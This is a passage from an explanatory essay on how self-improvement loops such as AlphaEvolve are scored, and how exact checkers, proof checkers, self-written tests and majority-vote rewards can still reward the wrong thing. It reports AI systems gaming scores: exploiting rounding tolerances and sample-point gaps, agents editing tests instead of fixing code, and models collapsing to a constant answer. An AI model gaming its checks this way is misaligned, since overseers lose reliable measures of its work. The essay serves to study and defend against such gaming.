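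The measurements in real use are the strongest evidence, because they don't depend on the simulator being accurate. But the figure comes from Google. Davis finds the engineering gains impressive but says the company published too little detail for him to assess them. The saving could also shrink if the mix of jobs changed, whereas the 512-point cap set will always be valid.

AlphaEvolve's other engineering tasks also combine guarantees with measurements:

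| Task | What is certain | What depends on tests or measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Cap sets (FunSearch) | The set is valid and has 512 points | Nothing |
| 4 × 4 matrices | The method is correct and uses 48 multiplications | Nothing |
| Data-center scheduling | The chosen machine can run the job | Capacity saved: 0.7% |
| Dividing up large matrix multiplications on Google's chips | The mathematical operation stays the same | Speed: 23% faster on average |
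| Rewriting code for attention, a core operation in language models | Nothing during the search; experts later confirmed the final code for all inputs | Correct output on random inputs; speed: 32% faster |

In the attention task, AlphaEvolve compared each candidate with the original code on random inputs. A candidate could pass this test and still fail on a rare input, so the final expert review was essential.

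### What the language model can read

FunSearch gives its language model almost no information about the evaluator. Davis writes that the model knows neither the problem nor the overall program. The prompt that Ellenberg and colleagues print for their version supports his claim about the program, since it leaves out both `solve` and `evaluate`. But he may overstate the claim about the problem, because the prompt keeps a short description at the top of the file and any comments inside the evolved function, where a user can describe the goal. The prompt doesn't include scores, but the order of the earlier functions shows which scored higher.

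AlphaEvolve gives its models much more information than FunSearch does. A prompt contains earlier programs with their scores, and usually the results of running them. Users can add equations, code or research papers. Novikov and colleagues don't state whether prompts normally include the evaluation function. In their example, the function is in the same file as the editable blocks, but they print only an abbreviated prompt, so readers can't tell whether the full prompt included it.

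According to Google Cloud, the prompt in the commercial version of AlphaEvolve includes only the editable block by default. Users can add the fixed code around it, which Google recommends for changes that require an understanding of the program's structure. Under either setting, the prompt includes an evaluator stored in a separate file only if the user supplies it as context.

Keeping the checker secret hardly matters when it is complete and exact. A model that knows every detail of the cap-set rule can raise its score only by finding a larger cap set, as long as it can't interfere with the check. Secrecy matters more for a data-center simulator, because a model that can read it might find ways in which the simulator differs from a real data center.

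### Which problems this defense excludes

Exact checking keeps a loop from accepting a wrong answer just because it sounds convincing. Fawzi and Romera Paredes (2023) give this as the evaluator's purpose in *FunSearch*, since the output of language models is often confident but false. This protection works only if someone can write down what counts as a correct answer.

Davis quotes the FunSearch team as saying that FunSearch works best on problems with a fast evaluator, a score that shows how much a candidate has improved, and a program with one part that can evolve separately. He suspects that it doesn't work at all without these conditions. He adds that a program with the chosen structure must be able to produce a good answer, which is hard to know in advance.

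The second condition excludes many mathematical questions. A search for large cap sets can progress from 400 points to 450, but a proof that no cap set exceeds a certain size is either correct or not, so scoring it gives the search little guidance.

AlphaEvolve relaxes some of these conditions, since it accepts slow evaluators and can rewrite most of a program. It still needs an automatic evaluator, and Novikov and colleagues call this requirement its main limitation. Many questions in the natural sciences require laboratory experiments that no program can carry out. Bug repair is only partly suitable, because a program can run tests but can't decide exactly whether a project's maintainers would accept a fix.

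Davis concludes that AlphaEvolve's range is "remarkably narrow" even among AI systems for mathematics. He objects that DeepMind had described only the 13 mathematical problems on which AlphaEvolve beat the best known answer, out of more than 50 it tried. An exact checker can't correct for this selective reporting. Even if all 13 answers are right, readers can't judge how often the method succeeds or why it fails.

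Some of the FunSearch researchers responded to Davis's earlier review. Davis wrote in a comment on cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's newsletter that they disagreed with some of his judgments but confirmed the facts they had checked.

Formal verification, in which a program checks a mathematical proof, could extend exact checking to more problems. Such a proof might show that an algorithm gives the right result for every possible input. DeepMind has used formal verification since AlphaEvolve's release. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, 2026) describes teams of agents that improve quantum algorithms for modeling fusion energy, chemistry and enzymes.

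### AlphaEvolve in 2026

When Davis wrote his notes in June 2025, nobody outside Google could use AlphaEvolve, although an open-source imitation called OpenEvolve had just appeared. Google Cloud opened a private preview that December and released the system to all its customers on July 9, 2026. Customers provide a starting algorithm and their goals, and AlphaEvolve searches for improvements (Beyer, 2026, *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*).

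AlphaEvolve's range of uses has also grown. In 2025, Davis saw no evidence that it was useful in science outside mathematics. A year after the system was announced, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) listed applications in physics and electricity grids as well as computing. These uses still depend on a score that a program can calculate, and many probably rely on simulations or measurements.

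Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* advises customers to divide their evaluators into three tiers of tests. The first tier checks whether a candidate can run and complies with security and other policies.

Davis had asked how much human work went into AlphaEvolve's successes. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of mathematicians and other experts using the system, gives a partial answer. It reports that the experts spent many months discovering constraints they had not written down and finding scores that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

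## How can an exact checker still reward the wrong thing?

An exact checker verifies only the condition its designers wrote into it. For cap sets, that condition fully captures the goal, because three points either lie on a line or don't. In other problems, designers have to approximate a quantity, combine several goals into one number, or turn an intention into a formal statement. A loop can exploit any difference between the resulting condition and the designers' goal.

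In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and saw what they call a "cheating phenomenon". The system sometimes found loopholes in the scoring instead of genuine solutions, for instance when a checker tested only a limited number of points for a condition that had to hold everywhere.

### Rounding and tolerances

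Computers usually store decimals to about 16 significant digits, so a checker that compares them often allows a small error. Suppose a program has to place circles of radius 0.5 without overlaps. The centers must be at least 1 apart, but a checker with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ accepts any distance of at least 0.999999. Two circles whose centers are 0.9999999 apart pass, although they overlap. A loop that rewards tighter packings will tend to find such arrangements, because moving the circles closer together raises the score slightly.

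Even a tiny scoring error can matter, because many new mathematical records improve on the old ones by tiny margins. On one problem, AlphaEvolve lowered the best known bound from about 0.380927 to 0.380924. A scoring error of a few millionths could produce a false improvement of the same size.

Exact arithmetic removes the tolerance. A checker that stores the distance between the circles as the fraction 9,999,999/10,000,000 finds that it is less than 1 and rejects the pair. Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a range certain to contain the true value, and the checker accepts the circles only if the whole range for their distance is at least 1. If two circles touch exactly, the range may include values below 1, so the checker can't confirm that they don't overlap. Designers can then shrink the circles slightly and accept a slightly lower score.

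Georgiev and colleagues used exact arithmetic where rounding caused trouble. For a problem about where a function last changes sign, they compared a fast floating-point checker, which they describe as leaky, with a slower one that used fractions. For another problem, which counts how often points lie on lines, they allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and lines with rational slopes and intercepts. This made every check exact but excluded arrangements that can't exist on a whole-number grid.

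An approximate answer can also be a step toward an exact one. AlphaEvolve found 593 spheres that can all touch a central sphere of the same size in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record. The numerical error was below about 10⁻²⁰, small enough for the researchers to prove that an exact arrangement exists. For spherical designs, sets of points that represent a whole sphere evenly, they accepted any error below 10⁻⁸, described the results as high-precision candidates, and left the proof to future work.

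### Gaps between the sample points

More precise arithmetic doesn't help if the checker tests too few points. The first problem the team tried had a score built from integrals, which a computer estimates by evaluating a function at many points. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and it always arrived at a highly irregular one that exploited the estimate to get an impossibly high score. As a simple illustration, a function that equals 10 at each of 1,000 sample points and 0 everywhere else has an estimated average of 10 and a true average of 0.

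The researchers would now restrict the search to step functions that are constant on intervals of equal width. The integral of such a function is the interval width multiplied by the sum of the heights, so the checker can compute it exactly.

A second case, which had no rounding problem, concerned how few triangles a large network can have for a given share of all possible connections. AlphaEvolve supplied 100 networks, each plotted as a point, with its share of possible connections on the horizontal axis and its share of possible triangles on the vertical axis. The checker joined the points with straight lines and rewarded a small area under them.

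However, the true minimum bulges upward between some points, so a straight line joining them can pass below it. A network with half of all possible connections can have no triangles, and one with two-thirds of them must have at least 22.2% of the possible triangles. Halfway between them, the line gives 11.1%, but the true minimum is 11.9%. AlphaEvolve placed its points so that the lines ran below the true minimum, and it scored better than the best possible answer.

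The researchers replaced the straight lines with a worst-case bound. Removing connections can't create triangles, so the minimum to the left of a point is no higher than the point itself. To the right, the minimum rises by at most 3 percentage points for each extra percentage point of connections. In the example, the left point gives an upper bound of 25% and the right point gives 22.2%, so the checker uses the lower one. That is far above the true 11.9%, but no choice of points can bring the score below the true value, and adding more points brings it closer. With this score, AlphaEvolve converged on the correct curve.

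Designers can also rule out the cases where numerical errors matter most. When AlphaEvolve searched for long cylinders that all touch one another, nearly parallel cylinders could have scored well because of small inaccuracies, so the researchers required every contact to fall inside a fixed cube. In a search for the largest solid that can pass through a corridor with two turns, they reported a proven volume of at least 1.81 and an estimated volume of 1.84, compared with their estimate of 1.77 for the best earlier candidate.

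### Partial credit

Designers rarely give a loop only a pass or a fail, because the search then can't tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt. Google Cloud's *Scoring approaches* recommends adding a finer measure of progress. For a program that plays a game, it suggests

score = matches won + *w* × (points scored ÷ points possible)

with *w* below 1. The fraction can't exceed 1, so an extra win always counts for more than any number of points. A larger weight can reverse the ranking:

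| Program | Matches won | Share of points | Score with *w* = 0.5 | Score with *w* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 40% | 6.2 | 10 |
| B | 5 | 90% | 5.45 | 14 |

The limit on *w* depends on how the designers count wins. If they use the win rate over ten matches, each win is worth only 0.1, so *w* has to be below 0.1.

Google Cloud's recommendations for scoring partly correct programs are hard to reconcile. Its guide to evaluator patterns recommends a score of 0.8 for a program that passes four of five tests, so that the search can build on it. Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target* recommends a hard gate that gives any incorrect program a failure score, no matter how fast it is, and calls this the primary defense against gaming.

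Partial credit becomes dangerous when designers add it to a reward for something else. Suppose

score = share of tests passed + 0.2 × speedup

A correct program at the original speed scores 1.2. One that skips a difficult case fails one test but runs three times as fast, so it scores 1.4. Designers can follow both pieces of advice by giving credit for speed only to programs that pass every test. A correct program then scores at least 1, above the 0.8 maximum for a program that fails one test.

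Even when the checker is exact, partial credit can steer the search toward bad programs. If the correct answer to four of five tests happens to be "no", a program that always prints "no" scores 0.8. It can't beat a correct program, but the loop may waste effort improving it.

### Penalties and weighted sums

As in the earlier example with a memory limit, a penalty that is too small lets an invalid candidate win. Suppose a program has to fit four squares of side 1 into the smallest possible larger square. The best valid container has side 2. If the container shrinks to 1.9 and one small square sits in each corner, the overlaps between all pairs add up to 0.42. The loop minimizes

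cost = side of container + *w* × total overlap

With *w* = 0.1, the invalid arrangement has a cost of 1.942, which is better than the valid one's cost of 2. With *w* = 1, the invalid arrangement's cost rises to 2.32, which is worse. Georgiev and colleagues used this kind of cost for their packing problems, and chose the penalty so that no locally best arrangement could contain an overlap.

The choice is simpler when the reward has an upper limit. In another problem, AlphaEvolve had to find a large set of numbers between 1 and *N* with no forbidden pairs. The score was the size of the set divided by *N*, minus the number of forbidden pairs. The first part can't exceed 1, so a set with even one forbidden pair can't score above zero.

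Weighted sums can fail even if no candidate breaks a rule. Google Cloud warns that with an objective of the form

objective = *w*₁*S*₁ + *w*₂*S*₂ + *w*₃*S*₃

When AlphaEvolve maximizes a weighted sum of three scores, it may concentrate on raising *S*₂ and ignore *S*₁ and *S*₃. Suppose a program sorts images into ten equally common categories. *S*₁ is its accuracy, *S*₂ is the number of images it handles per second, and *S*₃ is the share of memory it leaves free. The weights are 1, 0.01 and 1. A useful program with 95% accuracy, 100 images per second and half the memory free scores 2.45. A program that labels every image "cat" has 10% accuracy, but it scores 51 if it handles 5,000 images per second and leaves 90% of the memory free.

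Google suggests lowering the weight of the dominant part of the score, which may take two or three trial runs to get right, and dividing each measure by its starting value so that all of them begin at 1. Dividing isn't enough in this example, because speed still has no upper limit. If the useful program is the starting point, it now scores 3 with equal weights, while the "cat" program scores about 52, with 50 of that from speed. Capping the credit for speed would help, and so would rejecting any program below, say, 93% accuracy.

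### Exact scores on too few cases

A score also depends on which cases are tested. One of the 67 problems, from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, asks for the fewest rectangular tiles that cover an *n* × *n* grid while leaving exactly one square uncovered in each row and column. The prompt asked AlphaEvolve for a method that works for every *n*, but the evaluator scored only values of *n* that are perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found the best tiling for all of those values, such as 45 tiles for *n* = 36, but its results for other sizes were inconsistent. The checker would have judged tilings of those other sizes correctly, but the score didn't include them.

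Correct results at the tested sizes can also suggest a pattern that fails at larger sizes. In a problem about sums and products, AlphaEvolve did slightly better than a known general construction for prime numbers near a billion. The mathematicians concluded that the advantage came from minor features that stop mattering as the numbers grow.

*Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), which applies AlphaEvolve to three other problems, therefore leaves it to mathematicians to design scores that "genuinely reflect the intended mathematics", interpret the resulting constructions as conjectures or proof sketches, and supply the arguments that turn results on a finite set of cases into theorems.

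### How a proof checker works

A formal proof can cover infinitely many cases. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the author writes a statement and its proof in a precise language, and a small program called the kernel checks each step.

For example, the statement that the sum of two even numbers is even formally means that if *a* = 2*m* and *b* = 2*n*, then there is a whole number *k* for which *a* + *b* = 2*k*. The proof sets *k* = *m* + *n* and cites the rule that 2*m* + 2*n* = 2(*m* + *n*). The kernel confirms that this rule is an axiom or an already proved theorem, and that the resulting equation is the one the statement requires. If the proof had set *k* = *m* + *n* + 1, the two sides would not match and the kernel would reject it.

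Long proofs consist of many small steps like these, so nobody has to trust the person or model that wrote them. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this makes proof writing one of the best uses of language models. If the model invents nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude worked largely on its own for 11 days and wrote 13 million lines of Lean, including 29,500 intermediate theorems. Few people could read all of that, but the statement of the theorem fits on one line.

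A bug in the kernel could make it accept a false proof, so people sometimes check important proofs with other programs as well. Radar Digital's *Claude and the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that more than 175,000 modules of Lean code produced with Claude passed formal checks, including those by two independent verifiers.

Proof checking can also follow an AlphaEvolve search. Kakeya sets contain a line in every direction, and AlphaEvolve found new ones in a number system with finitely many elements. For a three-dimensional example, Georgiev and colleagues had one AI system write an ordinary proof and another, AlphaProof, translate it into Lean. The four-dimensional proof was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand.

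### What people still have to review

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes its statement, but a person has to judge whether the statement expresses what they want. Suppose the goal is a program that sorts a list, but the statement requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this statement, so the kernel will accept the proof. The statement must also require the output to contain the same items as the input.

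Definitions can weaken a statement less visibly. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0. If a designer uses natural numbers for bank balances, proving that no balance ever falls below zero is trivial, even if the real software allows overdrafts.

Axioms also need review because an agent could add one that asserts the theorem, and then prove the theorem in one line. Lean can list every axiom a proof depends on, including the one its placeholder for missing steps relies on, so a loop can reject any proof that uses an axiom outside a short approved list. The agent should submit only the proof and should not be able to edit the statement, definitions or approved list.

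As proofs become easier to produce, this review becomes a larger share of the work. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how the head of Anthropic's Claude Code had a model describe part of the company's software formally, mostly in Lean, which led to 16 sets of code changes that fixed bugs. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real but say the exercise didn't show that the software was correct, because a proof covers only the formal model and specification that someone has written. That logical point holds even though their employer sells verification services and so benefits if customers believe that specifications need experts.

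### A proof that software won't crash

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) shows how much can depend on the exact statement being proved. Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, all from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by fuzzing (feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes).

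Fuzzing can find crashes but can't prove there are none. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian report on the project, the researchers automatically converted existing fuzz tests into formal specifications, and Claude then wrote about 180 million lines of proof for Rocq, another proof assistant. In the process, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One of these bugs, in the widely used library libexpat, let certain inputs overflow a memory buffer.

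Claude proved a much narrower statement than "These 123 libraries are safe." The left column below follows the scope given in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

| What the proofs cover | What they leave open |
|---|---|
| 239 fuzz-test entry points in the 123 libraries | Functions that those tests never call |
| Inputs under 64 MB | Larger inputs |
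| Programs compiled for RISC-V chips, in a model of the chip and of Linux | The same libraries compiled for other chips; errors in the model |
| No crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion | Wrong results that cause none of these |

The choice of chip matters because the proofs are about compiled instructions, not the source code. This means nobody has to trust the compiler, which translates the source code into those instructions. But most laptops and servers have x86 or ARM chips, which use different instructions. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes a proof about a complete x86 program running on Linux and notes that x86 is much harder to model than RISC-V.

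The last row of the table matters most for security. A login function that accepts every password may never crash. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines logic bugs as behavior that conflicts with the implicit rules for how software should work, and explains that these bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

A self-improvement loop could widen this gap. If it rewarded only proofs that a program doesn't crash, the easiest image decoder to verify might be one that rejects every file with an error message. Requiring proof of a stronger statement, such as conformance to the format's standard, would exclude that decoder. OpenNET reports that in the same project, Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's zlib compression code conforms to RFC 1950, the published standard for the format. Most software has no standard that precise,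 so someone would have to write one before a loop could score programs against it.

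## Can a loop be scored by tests it writes itself?

Most tasks people give an agent have no formal specification or tests. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai et al., 2026) points out that such a task can't enter a self-improvement loop until someone writes a verifier, a program that passes or fails each attempt. Writing verifiers is slow, and people often get them wrong. When 93 developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, they flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions. Some loops therefore have a language model write the tests, as agents in the Infinity Machine do. Often the same model also writes the answers, so one misunderstanding can produce both a wrong answer and a test that accepts it.

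### A misread specification

One problem in HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python problems, asks for a program that sorts a list in ascending order if "sum(first index value, last index value)" is odd, and in descending order if it is even. The intended sum is of the first and last numbers only, but a model can also read it as the sum of every number from the first to the last.

Suppose a program must sort a list in ascending order if the first and last numbers add up to an odd number, and in descending order if they add up to an even number. For the list [3, 1, 2], that sum is 5, so the right answer is [1, 2, 3]. A model that misreads the rule and adds all three numbers gets 6, so it writes a program that returns [3, 2, 1]. If it then writes a test from the same misreading, the test requires [3, 2, 1] and the incorrect program passes.

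Running the test shows that the program finishes without an error on this list and that its output matches the expected one. A model judge that only reads the code could be wrong about either. But running the test can't show that [3, 2, 1] is the right answer, because the model supplied that answer. Locking the test file or hiding it from the agent doesn't fix this.

*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) looked for such errors in programs that simulate how structures bend and vibrate. Agents could test their code before submitting it. In 28.5% of the 249 incorrect submissions it examined, the tests shared a mistake with the code. Kimi K3, for example, misread a material parameter and used the same reading to calculate the expected results for its tests. The program passed those tests but failed four of the benchmark's five checks.

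In another 12.0% of cases, the agent changed a test, or its reading of the result, instead of fixing the code. Simpler faults were more common, and one submission could have several. In 73.1% of cases the tests covered too few situations, and in 70.3% they relied on general properties, such as symmetry, that a wrong program can also have. Language models assigned these categories, and the three initial judges fully agreed on only 104 of the 249 cases, so the percentages are approximate. They also cover only failed submissions, so they don't measure how often self-written tests mislead an agent overall.

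### Agreement between programs and tests

An early method tried to cancel out individual mistakes by sampling many programs and many tests. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, used one model for both, in four steps:

1. The model writes 100 programs and up to 500 tests for a problem.
2. The system runs every program on every test.
3. It groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests.
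4. It multiplies the number of programs in each group by the number of tests they pass, and picks a program from the group with the highest score.

In one problem, programs had to check whether every number in a list was below a threshold. A group of 61 correct programs passed 218 tests, while another 30 programs that mishandled numbers equal to the threshold passed 226. Multiplying the number of programs by the number of tests passed gave the correct group the higher score, 13,298 to 6,780, but counting only the tests would have selected the wrong group.

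With OpenAI's code-davinci-002, CodeT raised the share of HumanEval problems solved by a single chosen program from 47.0% to 65.8%. On CodeContests, a set of much harder problems, the share rose from 0.7% to 2.1%.

The method assumes that the model samples programs and tests independently, and that wrong programs rarely behave alike. A shared misreading breaks both assumptions. In the sorting problem, the top group contained four programs that added up the whole list, while the group with the right reading had only three. With a weaker model, Chen and colleagues found 53 of 164 problems where the model had written a correct program but CodeT didn't rank it first. They blamed most of these on the model's failure to understand the problem. More samples from the same model may not fix that, but tests from a stronger model raised the scores of four weaker models by 2 to 16 points across two benchmarks.

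*Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) uses the same kind of agreement to discard doubtful tests.

### Self-Challenging Agents

A model can also invent whole tasks. In *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents*, Zhou, Levine and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model, explore tools such as those of a simulated shop and then write tasks for itself. Each task has an instruction, a program that checks the result, an example solution and three failure cases. A filter keeps the task only if the example solution passes the check and every failure case fails. The same model then attempts the remaining tasks and trains on its successful attempts.

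The filter rejected most tasks. In the shop, 47.7% of proposed tasks had a check that ran, 9.5% also had an example solution that passed the check, and 5.2% passed the full filter.

Training with 800 tasks and 12,000 attempts raised the model's average success rate on four existing benchmarks from 12.0% to 23.5%. The benchmarks supplied the final tests, so the gain can't come from the model's own lenient checks. More than 60% of the gain came from web browsing, where success rose from 16.2% to 44.9%. Airline bookings improved much less, and success there rose only from 2.5% to 4.2%. An earlier method, in which the model judged its own attempts, averaged 12.9%.

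One of the researchers also inspected 50 attempts for each version of the filter. Requiring a working example removed many impossible tasks, but it left more checks that were too lenient, some of which passed even if the agent did nothing. With the failure cases added, none of the 50 attempts was a false pass, though the true rate could still be as high as about 6%. Many honest attempts still failed because the instructions were incomplete. For example, "Help me return one of my latest orders" doesn't identify the order.

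This filter tests whether the parts of a task are consistent with each other, so a consistent misunderstanding gets through. In the sorting example, a model could submit [3, 2, 1] as its example solution and the correct [1, 2, 3] as a failure case. The task would pass the filter, and training on it would reinforce the mistake.

### Training the coder and the tester together

Another approach is to train a model to write better tests. In *ReVeal* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), one model writes a program, writes tests for it, reads the test results and revises the program. The researchers trained it on 11,151 programming problems, each with a correct reference program and tests. During training, the system runs a self-written test on the model's program only if the reference program passes that test. It rewards the model for the share of its tests that the reference program passes, and scores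 the model's programs on the tests supplied with each problem.

After training, the reference programs are no longer available, and the system treats every self-written test as valid. By the end of training, the share of correct tests had risen from about 50% to nearly 90%. On LiveCodeBench, the model solved 36.9% of problems in the first round and 42.4% after 19 rounds, although training had allowed only three. In the version presented at the ICLR 2026 conference, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026) report improvement over more than 20 rounds.

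Even if five tests each had an independent 90% chance of being right, all five would be right only 59% of the time. In practice, the faulty tests did little damage, since revision turned just 0.18% of initially correct programs into wrong ones.

A test can also be correct but useless. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that rewarding tests just because correct programs pass them encourages trivial tests. Its method instead rewards tests that distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones, using existing tests to decide which programs are correct. ReVeal's test reward can encourage trivial tests for the same reason, but ReVeal partly offsets this by also giving tests credit when the next program improves. Both systems learned to write tests with help from outside answers, so neither shows that a loop can work without such answers.

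### Veritas: separating the writer from the measurement

In Veritas, a coding agent writes a verifier from the task and the starting state of its environment, without seeing a reference solution, official tests or other agents' attempts. The code that generates verifiers never imports the code that measures them, so the correct verdicts can't reach the agent that way. A separate program then tests the verifier. If the verifier crashes or accepts something known to be wrong, such as the untouched starting state, the agent gets one chance to repair it.

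The agent's instructions list the evidence that will be available to the verifier and prioritize evidence that is hard to fake. In a simulated banking task, an ordinary coding agent's verifier accepted a run because the customer had mentioned a date of birth, even though no identity check was recorded. The Veritas verifier checked the database for a record of the identity check and rejected the run.

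Zhang and colleagues measured how well the verifiers agreed with official verdicts, using

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of attempts on which the two agree and p_e is the share expected by chance. Agreement on 80% of attempts, when chance would give 50%, gives κ = 0.6. A missing verdict counts as an error. The table compares Veritas with the best of seven ordinary agent harnesses on each benchmark, all with the model GLM-5.2.

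| Benchmark | Veritas | Best ordinary harness |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (simulated customer service) | 0.787 | 0.726 |
| SWE-bench Verified (bug repair) | 0.720 | 0.693 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 0.465 | 0.387 |
| TB-Science (research tasks) | 0.548 | 0.474 |

Veritas leads on all four benchmarks, but each lead is smaller than the 0.083 difference between two runs of one ordinary harness on τ²-bench. With GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's own harness beat Veritas on all three benchmarks where the researchers could compare them.

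Most of Veritas's mistakes came from being too strict. On Terminal-Bench, its verifiers rejected 97% of attempts that did nothing, but accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. A loop with such a verifier would seldom reward an empty attempt, but it could discard many real improvements.

The researchers also ran a self-improvement loop on Veritas for 32 rounds. In each round, a model or the researchers proposed one change. A mechanical filter rejected changes that named a task or benchmark, or borrowed vocabulary from a reference solution. The loop then compared the verifiers' verdicts with the official verdicts on validation tasks. Of the four changes it kept, two added general principles for writing verifiers, and two only affected how verifiers were delivered on benchmarks outside the table.

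Both principles came from the first 11 rounds, when the gate had no significance test. In the last seven rounds, the gate required one and accepted nothing. The researchers added other important parts themselves after the loop ended, including the rule that database evidence takes priority. They also designed Veritas using the τ²-bench and SWE-bench tasks in the table, so the two benchmarks they added later are a fairer test. They have not yet used the generated verifiers to drive a self-improvement loop.

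### Checking the tests

**Known good and bad answers** can expose a faulty test before a loop relies on it. Zhang and colleagues checked τ²-bench's official verifiers this way. Each verifier had to pass the reference solution and harmless variations of it, such as one with an extra lookup. It also had to fail an agent that did nothing, and near misses with one step removed or one value changed. Only 89 of 146 tasks had verifiers that judged all of these correctly. Another 33 had verifiers that accepted at least one near miss, and on 23 tasks an agent could get full marks by doing nothing.

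This check requires a correct answer, which a loop without an outside checker may not have. Sometimes the verifier can start from an answer and construct a matching input. One TB-Science task asks for a program that locates damage in a plate from ultrasonic signals. The Veritas verifier added artificial damage to the signals at three points it chose, so it knew where the damage was. It rejected a placeholder program that always named the center of the plate. An ordinary harness's verifier accepted that program because it checked only the form of the output.

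Running tests on deliberately broken programs shows whether the tests can catch errors. Hamdi and colleagues counted a test as successful only if it accepted a reference program and rejected faulty versions. GPT-6 Astra did best, with 82.6% of its tests succeeding. Skill at writing programs did not guarantee good tests. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest success rate at writing correct programs, 87.1%, but only 49.9% of its tests succeeded.

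Without a reference program, designers can only plant errors in the candidate. If the candidate misreads the task, tests based on the same misreading may catch every planted error and still pass the original candidate. Coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, has a similar limit. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) finds that coverage could be a moderate guide to bug detection when a model wrote the tests from correct code, but cautions against relying on it when the code contains the bug.

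**Tests written from the request** are less likely to copy the candidate's mistakes. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) examined faulty programs from five models. When the models wrote tests after the faulty code, the tests caught about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% when they wrote tests from the task description alone. Even the tests written from the description missed three-quarters of the faults, partly because the researchers had selected faults that were hard to catch.

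A model that reads buggy code can write tests that require the bug. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) gives an example from a real Java bug. A function should treat two pieces of text as equal if their contents match, even if they are stored in different formats. The buggy version returned "false" for different formats, and a model that read it wrote a test requiring that answer. The researchers had the model describe the function's purpose and then write tests from the description. This caught more bugs, but only if they removed the code from the test-writing prompt entirely. The description can still inherit the bug, since the model writes it from the code.

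Designers can also give the testing to a separate agent. Hamdi and colleagues gave a tester the task description and a compiled program it could run, but not the source code. With GPT-6 Astra as coder and Claude Fable 5.1 as tester, the estimated chance of three correct programs in three attempts was 88.8%. When each model wrote code alone in a single pass, the figures were 68.8% for Astra and 79.4% for Fable. The pair could also run and revise code, so the separate tester may not account for all of the improvement. Over 170 runs, including some with the roles reversed, the tester approved 16 incorrect programs.

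**A small externally labelled set** measures all these errors together. People or an existing benchmark supply the correct verdict for some attempts, and designers check how often the self-written tests agree. With 50 labelled attempts and 90% agreement, the standard error is about 4 points, which is small enough to spot a bad set of tests but too large to choose between two good ones. If the loop keeps using these labels to select better tests, they become a less reliable measure, as any hidden set does when it is reused this way.

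### Rewarding the majority answer

Some training loops use no tests and instead reward a model for agreeing with itself. *TTVS* (2026) describes a method that samples several answers to a question and treats the most frequent one as correct. Each answer that matches it gets a reward of 1, and every other answer gets 0.

Suppose the right answer is 15, but the model answers 12 in 45% of its attempts and 15 in 40%. The majority vote will usually select 12, so rewarding answers that match the vote makes 12 more common and more likely to win later votes. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves in a simplified setting that this reward drives the model toward whichever answer it was already most likely to give. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) describes this as a race between the leading answers that is settled early in training.

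If the most common answer is usually right, the same process can make a model more reliable. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) notes that these methods often help at first but collapse with prolonged training. It cites an earlier finding that training was stable with up to 128 problems, while sets of 512 or more consistently led to gaming. Adding problems can make collapse more likely because the model uses the same weights for all of them, so a change that favors an answer to one problem can spread to others. Removing the shared part of the updates prevented the collapse, and restoring it caused the collapse again.

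*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from step 846 of a training run. A small Qwen model, asked to prepare a sugar solution, correctly calculated that it needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a physics problem after deriving the right formula. It received the full reward because all its sampled answers agreed.

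*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) proposes keeping the majority reward but using it to update only the model's reasoning, not its final answer. Its theoretical analysis finds that this prevents the collapse to one shared answer. But a stable majority can still be wrong, and according to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), the question of when training without labels works is unsettled.

A loop that rewrites only the harness would have the same weakness if its gate rewarded agreement between repeated runs, because a prompt telling the agent to always answer 0 would get a perfect score. Measuring accuracy on even a few dozen externally labelled questions would reveal the problem, which the reward alone would not.

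## Can a model judge serve as the score?

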